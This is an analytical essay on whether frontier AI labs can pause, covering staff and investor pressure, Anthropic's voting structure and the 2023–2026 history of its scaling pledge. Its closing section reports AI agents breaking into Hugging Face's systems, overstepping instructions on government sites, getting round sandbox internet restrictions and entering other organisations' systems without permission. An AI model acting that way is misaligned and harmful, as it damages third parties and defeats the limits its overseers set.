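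Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made their threat to resign credible. Without it, anyone who resigned would have given up a salary as well as the chance to sell shares. The offer greatly reduced that risk, while the directors faced controlling a company with almost no staff. The signatories wrote that the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. But destroying the company would not have stopped the research, since Microsoft would have employed most of the researchers and already had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology.

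### An unexplained dismissal

The directors were deciding whether Altman should stay, not whether to pause any work. WilmerHale, a law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, concluded that it resulted from a loss of trust between Altman and the board and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not cause it.

The employees complained that the board had not given them written evidence for its accusation, despite their many requests. They had to choose between a successful leader they knew and an accusation nobody would explain. A board that halted a launch over a dangerous test result could show the staff that result, and some of them might support the halt.

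It is also hard to tell how much the tender offer influenced the signatories. TIME notes that the staff held valuable equity, but they might also have signed out of loyalty to Altman, anger at the board's silence, or reluctance to be the only one on their team who hadn't. The November 2023 reversal is therefore strong evidence that staff can overturn a board's decision, but much weaker evidence that they would do so to prevent a pause.

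### Would staff resist a pause?

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that employees might resist a pause in frontier training. Its author admits to knowing almost nothing about how labs work internally and assumes that they have no real plans for a pause. If a lab suddenly stopped frontier training, many researchers would have little to do and some might lose their jobs. The pause would most affect researchers who make models more capable, and they tend to have high status and long-standing connections in the company. They could rally their colleagues against the pause or move to a rival that was still training.

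Departures would hurt the lab and could make the pause less useful. Researchers who move to a rival take their knowledge with them, which may help the rival reach the dangerous level of capability sooner. A lab that expects this has less reason to pause.

The post suggests several ways to reduce the resistance. A lab could warn staff when a pause was becoming likely, perhaps using an internal prediction market, and keep an up-to-date plan for reassigning them. It could also offer unhappy employees paid leave, for several years if necessary. Agreements between companies would help too, because employees would have fewer places to go where training continued.

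A commenter proposed that labs pay staff mainly in cash, because a pause that reduces future profits also reduces the pay of staff who receive shares. Another reply suggested buying back shares that employees already hold.

Anthropic has done a little of this, though not necessarily for that reason. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that in 2025 the company let people who had worked there for at least two years sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each. Someone with $5 million of shares could sell $1 million and still have $4 million at stake. The price valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. Its valuation had grown more than twentyfold by the time it listed in November 2026, so anyone who sold in 2025 gave up a large gain. That could make employees less willing to sell early, even if selling would make them more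 independent.

Equity can also keep people at a lab that pauses. Employees usually earn their shares over several years and lose any they haven't yet earned if they leave. A researcher with $10 million of unearned shares might wait out a six-week pause rather than start again at a rival. Equity works this way only while employees expect the shares to keep their value, so it should retain staff better during a short pause than during one with no clear end. Anthropic's share price rose on the day Amodei publicised its training delay, which suggests that a short pause need not make staff poorer.

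Other replies to the LessWrong post discussed researchers left idle by a pause. One commenter suggested giving everyone a "pause role", a safety project they would join if training stopped, but doubted that a large company could reassign so many people within days. Another pointed out that software companies often reorganise on short notice. Engineers who keep servers running could continue much as before, and good researchers probably already have ideas for safety work. One reply noted that the switch would be easier for a lab that already devoted a large share of its resources to safety.

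By that standard, Anthropic might find the switch difficult. About 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July 2026 went to safety, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). Compute isn't the same as staff, and some safety research needs few chips, but moving the other 94% of its research compute to safety would still be a huge change.

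The most pessimistic commenter argued that paying researchers to do nothing would fail because newcomers would learn the same skills and AI would increasingly replace human researchers. Anthropic's prospectus gives some support to the second point. It states that the company's models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). As models do more of the research, threatening to resign gives staff less leverage, whether they want to prevent a pause or force one.

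### Money with a deadline

Since 2023, OpenAI's investors have attached explicit conditions to some of their money. Investors in an October 2024 funding round could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. The existing structure capped investors' profits, and they wanted ordinary shares without a cap.

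Under a condition like this, the cost of a delay depends on when it happens. Suppose an investor will pay $20 billion only if a company completes a deal by 31 December. A ten-day delay at the start of December may cost the company nothing, but one at the end of the month costs it the $20 billion. The cost of idle chips, by comparison, builds up gradually.

A scheduled model launch goes ahead if everyone waits, whereas OpenAI would have lost up to $20 billion if its directors had waited past the December deadline. A director who wanted more time to consider the restructuring would have had to argue that the delay was worth that much. Anyone whose consent the company needed could also demand more as the deadline approached. The investor could force a decision about who controls the company without having any view on safety.

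SoftBank's deadline put pressure on OpenAI to finish restructuring, but it didn't determine what the directors decided. OpenAI also needed regulators' approval, which limited what it could agree to. It had planned to end the non-profit's control over the business, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It completed the restructuring on 28 October, two months before the deadline, with the non-profit still in control. The attorneys general also secured a commitment that OpenAI's safety committee could halt releases.

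In March 2026 OpenAI closed a $122 billion round that valued it at $852 billion. Part of the money was again conditional. Amazon invested $15 billion at first and committed another $35 billion if OpenAI met certain conditions. Press reports at the time said that one condition might be a stock market listing. If so, managers preparing to list would have a reason to avoid a long pause, even though the agreement did not mention a model.

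None of this proves that a funding condition has made OpenAI release a model it would otherwise have held back. The company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra's release while preparing for its own stock market listing. The clearest evidence of investor influence concerns OpenAI's corporate structure, which affects who can stop later releases.

### Votes at Anthropic

In November 2023, Anthropic's clients and investors worried that the company's unusual structure could lead to a crisis like OpenAI's. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not. Anthropic has since become the first frontier lab to sell shares to the public, and most of its voting rules protect its leaders from those shareholders.

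Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, and its first trades valued it at about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. Members of the public buy Class A shares, which have one vote each but together carry only 49.9% of the vote on general shareholder matters, no matter how many Anthropic issues. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with the other 50.1%.

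The co-founders decide by majority how to use that vote. If they cannot agree, the vote generally follows that of the public shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The arrangement starts to wind down if fewer than three co-founders remain for 90 days, and Anthropic takes back the share after another 450 days (Libnanews, *Anthropic*).

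The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors. The co-founders and public shareholders elect the other three. The trustees can replace their four directors, but they cannot dismiss the CEO, Dario Amodei, themselves and have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a release, they would have to persuade the board or appoint directors who would act, which could take longer than the time available before a launch.

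Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the co-founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Before the listing, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no way in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation for shareholders to override the trust without its consent. Loops thought any such power must be in the trust's own agreement, which is not public.

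If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has written into its rules something similar to the power that OpenAI's staff used informally in 2023. This could protect the company from rash trustees, but it could also let a launch go ahead that the trustees had good reason to stop, if the co-founders and most employees wanted to proceed. Even without Class E, Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave for a rival.

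Anthropic's co-founders also have a lot of money at stake. Together they own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* shows that each kept more than 237 million shares after selling about 3.4 million. A 10% fall from the listing price would cost each of them about $2 billion on paper. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so each would personally lose about $400 million. The pledge weakens their financial reason to avoid a pause, although they may still want to have more to give away.

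### Safety before returns

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Directors who paused a model could cite this duty to defend the lost profit, but it leaves them so much discretion that they could usually defend a release as well. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, not members of the public whom a model might harm. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must hold at least $2 million of stock, individually or together.

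Anthropic told investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests even in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. It also warned that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The company cited two examples of restraint: its limited release of Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyberattack skills, and its choice not to build image and video generators. It called these generators commercially attractive but said it wanted to use its compute for its research and safety priorities.

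The prospectus has about 80 pages on risk, including the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. Its warnings make it harder for shareholders to complain later that they weren't told a pause was possible, but they don't commit Anthropic to pausing. Companies also have a legal reason to disclose every serious risk they can think of, so the length of the list is little evidence of how managers would act.

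Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic gives investors reasons to expect it to keep moving fast. It tells them that it needs to keep releasing new models and that the returns on its safety spending are uncertain. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He reads its business plan as centered on using AI to build better AI, with Anthropic expecting to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

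Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay called for slower progress. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, the company explained that he had meant future models able to automate AI research completely, not current ones. That position is consistent, but investors who read the prospectus could reasonably expect releases to continue until Anthropic says it has reached such a model.

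### Employees who want to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter in favour of slowing AI development. More people signed it than signed OpenAI's letter in 2023, but they came from several much larger workforces. OpenAI's signatories were more than 90% of one company and threatened to leave within days. Signing the 2026 letter required less sacrifice, so the two totals are a poor measure of how strongly each group felt.

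Some employees have left AI companies at large financial risk, which is good evidence that equity doesn't decide everyone's views. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that it would not take back former employees' vested shares.

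A resignation over safety may do little to stop a launch. It can draw public attention to a problem, but it also removes someone who might have objected at the next meeting. If cautious employees are more likely to leave, those who stay will be more inclined to go ahead with launches. Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade above 10%, stayed at Anthropic as a safety researcher.

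Employees who want their lab to keep training models have an advantage when they threaten to leave, because rivals that are still training models will hire them. Those who want it to stop have fewer places to go, though demand for safety researchers helps some of them. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's safety work, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. But an engineer who wants all frontier training to slow down cannot achieve that by moving to another frontier lab.

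So far, staff pressure has done more to keep labs developing AI than to make them pause, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one case, in which nobody had proposed a pause. How staff would affect a future pause would probably depend on its length and on what the lab told them. If managers showed them a worrying test result, gave them other work and set a clear condition for restarting, few would have much reason to revolt. An unexplained, open-ended halt while rivals were hiring would put them in a position much closer to that of OpenAI's employees in 2023.

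## Anthropic's pause pledge from 2023 to 2026

A lab can promise in advance to stop under certain conditions, to try to protect that future decision from pressure by staff, investors and customers. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, and dropped the promise in February 2026. It is not known to have paused anything under the promise.

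### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The policy matched levels of dangerous capability with sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). For example, a model that could help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon needed ASL-3 safeguards, which included filters against misuse and protection against theft of the model. If Anthropic's models reached a capability level before the matching safeguards were ready, the company had to stop.

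Anthropic said in its 2023 announcement, quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation. The wording was firmer by May 2025, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

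The table compares the original policy with its replacement, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When must Anthropic stop? | When a model reaches a danger level before the safeguards for it are ready | Only if it has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals are demonstrably careful, and it cannot yet match the required standard of safety |
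| Who judges? | Anthropic, using tests its board approved in advance | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy |
| Do careless rivals matter? | Only in an extreme emergency | Yes, they usually remove the duty to delay |
| Who can amend the policy? | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same |
| What happens if safeguards are late? | A pause | Anthropic reports publicly that it missed its goal |

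The amendment rule is the only row that stayed the same. To amend the policy, the board needs the trust's advice but not its consent, although the trust can replace the directors it elects. Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. An ordinary careless competitor was now enough to trigger the exception, but it was in a footnote and few readers seem to have paid it much attention.

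### When the new policy requires a delay

Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to delaying development and deployment in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic first defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

- Anthropic has such a model or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The duty ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
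- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

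Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are each a few months from a highly capable model, and one of the rivals has weak safeguards. Anthropic has no duty to wait, because it has no clear lead and not every competitor is careful. This could easily be the normal situation, because the leading American labs are so close together.

The policy also favours proceeding when Anthropic lacks information about its rivals. Each duty to delay depends on clear or strong evidence about other companies, which Anthropic expects it will often not have. If Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are, it therefore has no duty to delay, even if they are very careful.

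Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In April 2026 it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, which its public changelog (Anthropic, 2026) describes as a clarification. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), published in July, says Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the two duties do not cover. Anthropic did pause some work later that year. But neither statement changes what happens if nobody decides whether to pause.

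Anthropic has also changed the definition of a highly capable model. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress in AI. The second test is demanding. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much compute and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would mean making two years' progress in one, or roughly an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would probably not achieve that.

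The July revision also clarified that steady or slowing progress does not meet the second test, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic argues that the test is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress does not qualify. AI could therefore do much of Anthropic's research before either duty to delay applied. The policy in force until February 2026 had an earlier threshold. Once AI could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to show that it had reduced the risks of misaligned models to an acceptable level.

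### Reports and goals in place of the pledge

Anthropic still makes some promises regardless of what its rivals do. It promises to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections and to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it grades itself on. It also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the danger from its models and explains why the benefits justify continuing. The reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, which Williams and Freund consider a real advance because a model can be dangerous before its release.

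If Anthropic believes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but argues for continuing partly because its rivals pose that risk anyway, it must describe how it compares with those rivals and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This gives the trust a veto over the report, which it doesn't have over changes to the policy.

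An outside expert has to review a Risk Report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to ask for a review at other times, and it must approve the reviewers.

### Anthropic's reasons

Version 3.0 presents the change as the answer to a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful lab paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

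Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). He also told the magazine that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", a remark that Futurism repeats.

The other main reason for the change was that Anthropic's tests did not give clear answers. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had expected to apply stricter safeguards when a model clearly crossed a threshold, then use the evidence to argue to other companies and governments that everyone should do the same. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials with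 real participants could give better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available before the results are.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gives the most detailed account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He had helped METR develop the general idea of such policies in 2023. He thinks there may be a vast gap between being unable to show that a model is safe and being able to convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects that a lab that paused alone in that position would look alarmist, and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

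The next levels of safeguards also looked unachievable. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers once models became capable enough, and Anthropic's leaders thought models could reach that point within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection in time without pausing development, "potentially for years", or accepting restrictions with a similar effect. Anthropic cites a study by RAND, a research institute, which concluded that the highest level of security is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

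Karnofsky's most revealing reason is that the pledge put pressure on how Anthropic judged its own models. Because the company would have to pause if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think it made any unreasonable calls. Boeing's contract with Southwest created a similar incentive, since a severe penalty for an unwelcome finding gives everyone in the company a reason to hope that nobody makes it.

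This is a good argument against letting the people who would lose from crossing a threshold judge whether it has been crossed. Anthropic removed most of that loss. It could instead have had someone outside the company make the judgement, although it says no well-established organisations do this work yet.

### The critics' case

Critics mostly accept that pausing alone would have serious drawbacks, but they object that Anthropic gained trust from a promise it then treated as optional. Karnofsky concedes that readers could easily think the company was binding itself to the mast, like Odysseus, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". One critic recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in this way. Critics argue that if Anthropic had always meant to keep the pledge only while its rivals made similar ones, it could have said so in the main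 text.

They also object to the timing. Anthropic relaxed several requirements shortly before they would have mattered:

- In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Two months later it applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, so the commitment would have required tests for ASL-4.
- On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves its ASL-3 security had to stop. It released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need that security, later the same month.
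- On 10 February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Version 3.0 removed that threshold two weeks later.

The pattern was already drawing criticism at Claude Opus 4's release, when *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum.

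Anthropic gave a reason for each change. For example, it argued plausibly that the ASL-3 biological threat came mainly from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, and that a few employees with access to the model would add little to it. But Karnofsky also writes that protection against such insiders would have been unrealistic "for the amount of time we ended up having". Time was short only because Anthropic was going to release the model that month, and the original pledge called for delaying the model in that situation.

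### The right to amend

Anthropic's defenders reply that the company never gave up the right to change the policy. It had always said it would revise the policy, and the rules for amending it were public. The exception for rivals made the commitments conditional, at least in principle, from October 2024 at the latest. Karnofsky adds that he never regarded a voluntary pause as a core goal. He hoped the policies would push companies to prepare safeguards early and give regulators something to copy.

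Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's defences against biological misuse are stronger than they would have been without something like the pledge, because building them required cooperation from many teams with other priorities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the pledge's publication. California, New York and the European Union have since required developers to publish frameworks of this kind.

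This reply answers the charge that Anthropic broke its own rules, since the company followed the amendment procedure. It is less convincing on whether the company should have relied on that procedure. Karnofsky quotes METR's original 2023 proposal, under which a lab could keep going if careless rivals made stopping pointless. The lab would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its work was no longer safe. Making that admission would have been embarrassing, which gave a lab some reason not to use the exception.

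Karnofsky considered keeping the pledge until Anthropic needed the exception. He decided against it partly because he doubted the announcement would alarm anyone and feared other labs would learn that they could drop commitments as soon as those became inconvenient. He also thought two incompatible plans would confuse staff. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to agree that openly dropping the pledge was better than keeping one Anthropic would not follow. They still think a public pause would have sent a much stronger warning than a Risk Report that describes a high risk and then defends going ahead.

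### Three explanations for the change

Anthropic may have dropped the pledge because a pause would have cost too much money, because it feared falling behind less careful rivals, or because it had learned that the policy was badly designed. Any of these reasons would lead a company to remove the pledge before it took effect. The reasons are also hard to separate, because competition is much of what makes a pause expensive, and a rule's flaws become most obvious when people are about to apply it.

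In 2024, Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval between evaluations to six months. It explained that the shorter interval had forced staff to prioritize frequent tests over good ones. The motive is hard to judge from this change, because a company would have made it whether it wanted better tests or less scrutiny.

The timing of Karnofsky's proposal is some evidence that the revision was honest. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before Anthropic adopted it and more than a year before the company signed its $100 billion commitment to Amazon, so it was not a hurried response to one launch or contract. But he could already foresee in 2025 what a pause would cost, and he has a large financial interest in Anthropic through his marriage to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder. He also says openly that he wants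 to reduce risk at a reasonable cost to the business, because excessive demands would provoke a backlash against safety work.

The two remaining duties to delay fit the competition explanation best. Idle chips cost Anthropic the same whether or not a rival is close behind, so a company worried only about that expense would have little reason to promise a delay when it has a clear lead. But such promises require little if the conditions rarely occur, so Anthropic's actions would be a better test. Competition would look like an excuse if Anthropic still found reasons to proceed when it had a clear lead and a worrying model, or when all its rivals had become demonstrably careful.

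Williams and Freund suggest some tests that do not require waiting. If collective action is the problem, Anthropic should be pressing hard for regulation that would bind everyone, and in early 2026 they thought its efforts fell short of what its own argument required. They also point out that Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as to maintain minimum staffing for its safety goals or to get the board's approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Neither promise would have forced it to pause alone, so fear of careless rivals does not explain very well why it didn't make them. Anthropic's later decision to give the trust more power over external reviews counts slightly in its favour.

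Internal records would help more than any of this. Drafts from 2025 and board minutes could show whether anyone estimated the cost of a pause, which alternatives Anthropic rejected, and what the trust advised. Karnofsky has also written a private document on when he thinks a lone pause would be right. If he published it before those circumstances arose, outsiders could later check whether Anthropic acted on it.

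On the public evidence, this was a considered decision, since it took a year and required board approval, and Anthropic explained it at length. Fear of falling behind clearly influenced the content, and the growing burden of compliance probably influenced the timing, but neither shows that the reasons were insincere.

### Careless rivals and the Seoul commitments

Other labs' policies have also allowed for careless competitors. Labs revise these documents often, and the following versions date from 2025.

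OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was vaguer, and stated that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month used the test of whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a Meta model might not count if a rival's model already made the same attack possible.

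OpenAI's exception depends on a release, which outsiders can see. Anthropic's 2024 exception could apply when a rival was only on track to reach a threshold, which is much easier to claim and harder to check. OpenAI's conditions are also useful because they make relaxing the rules a deliberate, public act.

All these clauses share a problem: the least careful company can lower everyone's standards without persuading anyone that the risk is acceptable. If one lab releases a dangerous model with poor safeguards, a second may relax its own rules while staying slightly more careful, and a third may then cite both to justify doing the same. Anthropic's new duties have the opposite problem, because one careless competitor prevents the second duty from applying. Karnofsky expects these duties to do little good or harm, since labs know little about each other's precautions. A coordinated pause would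 avoid both problems if labs could verify it.

Sixteen AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, had made a stricter promise when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. The commitments contain no exception for what rivals do.

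Version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise. It allows Anthropic to continue when the company considers the industry's risk high, if the board and the trust approve the reasoning. Anthropic could answer that the Seoul text lets each company define its own thresholds, so Anthropic may base them on how much risk it adds to what others already pose. On that reading, a company can keep the promise however dangerous its models are, as long as its competitors' models are about as dangerous. The commitments are voluntary, and no outside body can rule that a company has broken them.

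### What it costs to change a pledge

A pledge should make a halt easier to propose. In the hypothetical lab described at the start, anyone who called for a halt would have had to defend it to colleagues. With a pledge in place, that person can point out that the company has already committed to stopping. But if colleagues can reply that the policy should be updated, the person has to defend the pledge as well as the halt.

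A company acting in its own interest will keep a pledge it can amend only if

C − B < A

where C is the cost of the pause, B is what the company thinks the pause is worth, and A is the cost of amending the pledge. A includes staff time, lost trust and the awkwardness of explaining the change.

This fits what Anthropic did. It put the ASL-3 safeguards in place, which took a lot of work but did not require a long pause. The higher levels might have required stopping for years, with little benefit in Anthropic's view if others carried on. Amending the policy took about a year of internal effort and damaged Anthropic's reputation somewhat. That public retreat might have been worse for the company than a two-week pause, but it would not have been worse than a two-year pause.

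Amending a pause pledge also does more damage to a company's reputation as the moment to pause approaches. Rewriting the rules the week after a model fails a test looks much worse than rewriting them a year earlier for general reasons. Karnofsky makes a similar point in explaining why Anthropic did not wait until the last possible moment. He thought waiting would encourage other labs to lower their standards too. A company that foresees an expensive pause therefore has a reason to amend early, before anyone can point to a particular model that the old rule would have stopped.

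Anthropic's board could approve the change to the pledge in 2026 without the consent of anyone who would bear the risk of continued development but not the cost of a pause. As long as that remains true, stronger wording would only make the pledge more embarrassing to amend, and embarrassment is unlikely to outweigh the cost of a long pause.

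## The training pauses and cancelled release of 2026

Anthropic paused several pieces of work after dropping its pledge in February 2026, and OpenAI twice stopped training its latest models. These pauses are the strongest evidence against the view that commercial momentum leaves labs unable to stop. They show less about what a lab does when it can't tell whether a model is dangerous, because most followed an incident.

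### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems about a week earlier, during an evaluation (Fortune, 2026). It later deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the break-in. On 20 July it shut down a computing service that its training runs relied on, then restored it with tighter restrictions, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

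The table shows the stops that followed. The August details come from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra is the model OpenAI released in September as GPT-6 Astra. "Critical" is a danger level in the company's Preparedness Framework. In cybersecurity, it covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

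| Date in 2026 | What stopped | What continued | Trigger | Length | Restart condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From late July | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Some other research, and work on customer products | The Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks | More secure research systems and wider monitoring |
| From 7 August | Internal Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Astra work that met the rules | Tests could not rule out Critical hacking ability | Varied; much of the work was still on hold on 18 August | Each piece of work had to meet the new rules |
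| Until 28 August | The largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning | Smaller training runs and tests | The break-in and the early evidence about Astra | Start date unpublished | More evidence of alignment, and stricter safety and security requirements |
| About 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Work on less capable models | An agent in training got round internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot | 11 days | Confidence in additional safeguards |
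| Late September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI hoped to keep training from the same base model | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests | Permanent | None, because OpenAI cancelled the release |

The last row rests on a *Wall Street Journal* report, not on a statement by OpenAI.

Outsiders can't tell which person or committee ordered each stop, because OpenAI writes only "we" in its posts. The government does not appear to have ordered the August delay. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

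Press accounts differ on what prompted the September pause and when it began. The Los Angeles Times's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to stop on Friday 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had overstepped their instructions on federal websites during the summer. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) instead attributes the pause to the agent that reached the chatbot. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI later said it restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start around 20 September, so 25 September was probably when the public learned of the pause.

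### Pauses at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests, and it found that its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. In a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic explained what it had paused. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports the same pauses but relies on that post, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

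Several of the pauses concerned *training environments*, the simulated tasks on which a model practises during reinforcement learning.

| Date | What stopped | What continued | Trigger | Length | Restart condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Changes to the main training environments | Testing and repair of existing environments | Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them | About a month | Staff had to re-certify every repaired environment |
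| April to early summer 2026 | Most new product features, and some researchers' usual work | Work by teams that had not moved to security | Security risks were growing faster than defences | Until early summer for most teams | Each team had to meet strict exit criteria |
| July and August 2026 | Outside tests of unreleased models' hacking ability and, briefly, internal ones | Other testing | Models' unauthorised access during tests | Over by 31 August | New monitoring, and safety rules for outside testers |
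| July and August 2026 | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Lower-risk environments | The same incidents | Several weeks; some were still on hold on 31 August | New monitoring software, plus manual review for some |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | Pretraining of a new base model | Sales of released models | Risk of theft | Six weeks | Amodei's satisfaction with safety progress |

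Anthropic's account also leaves out who made most of these decisions. But Anthropic says its security team directed the spring security work, a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy.

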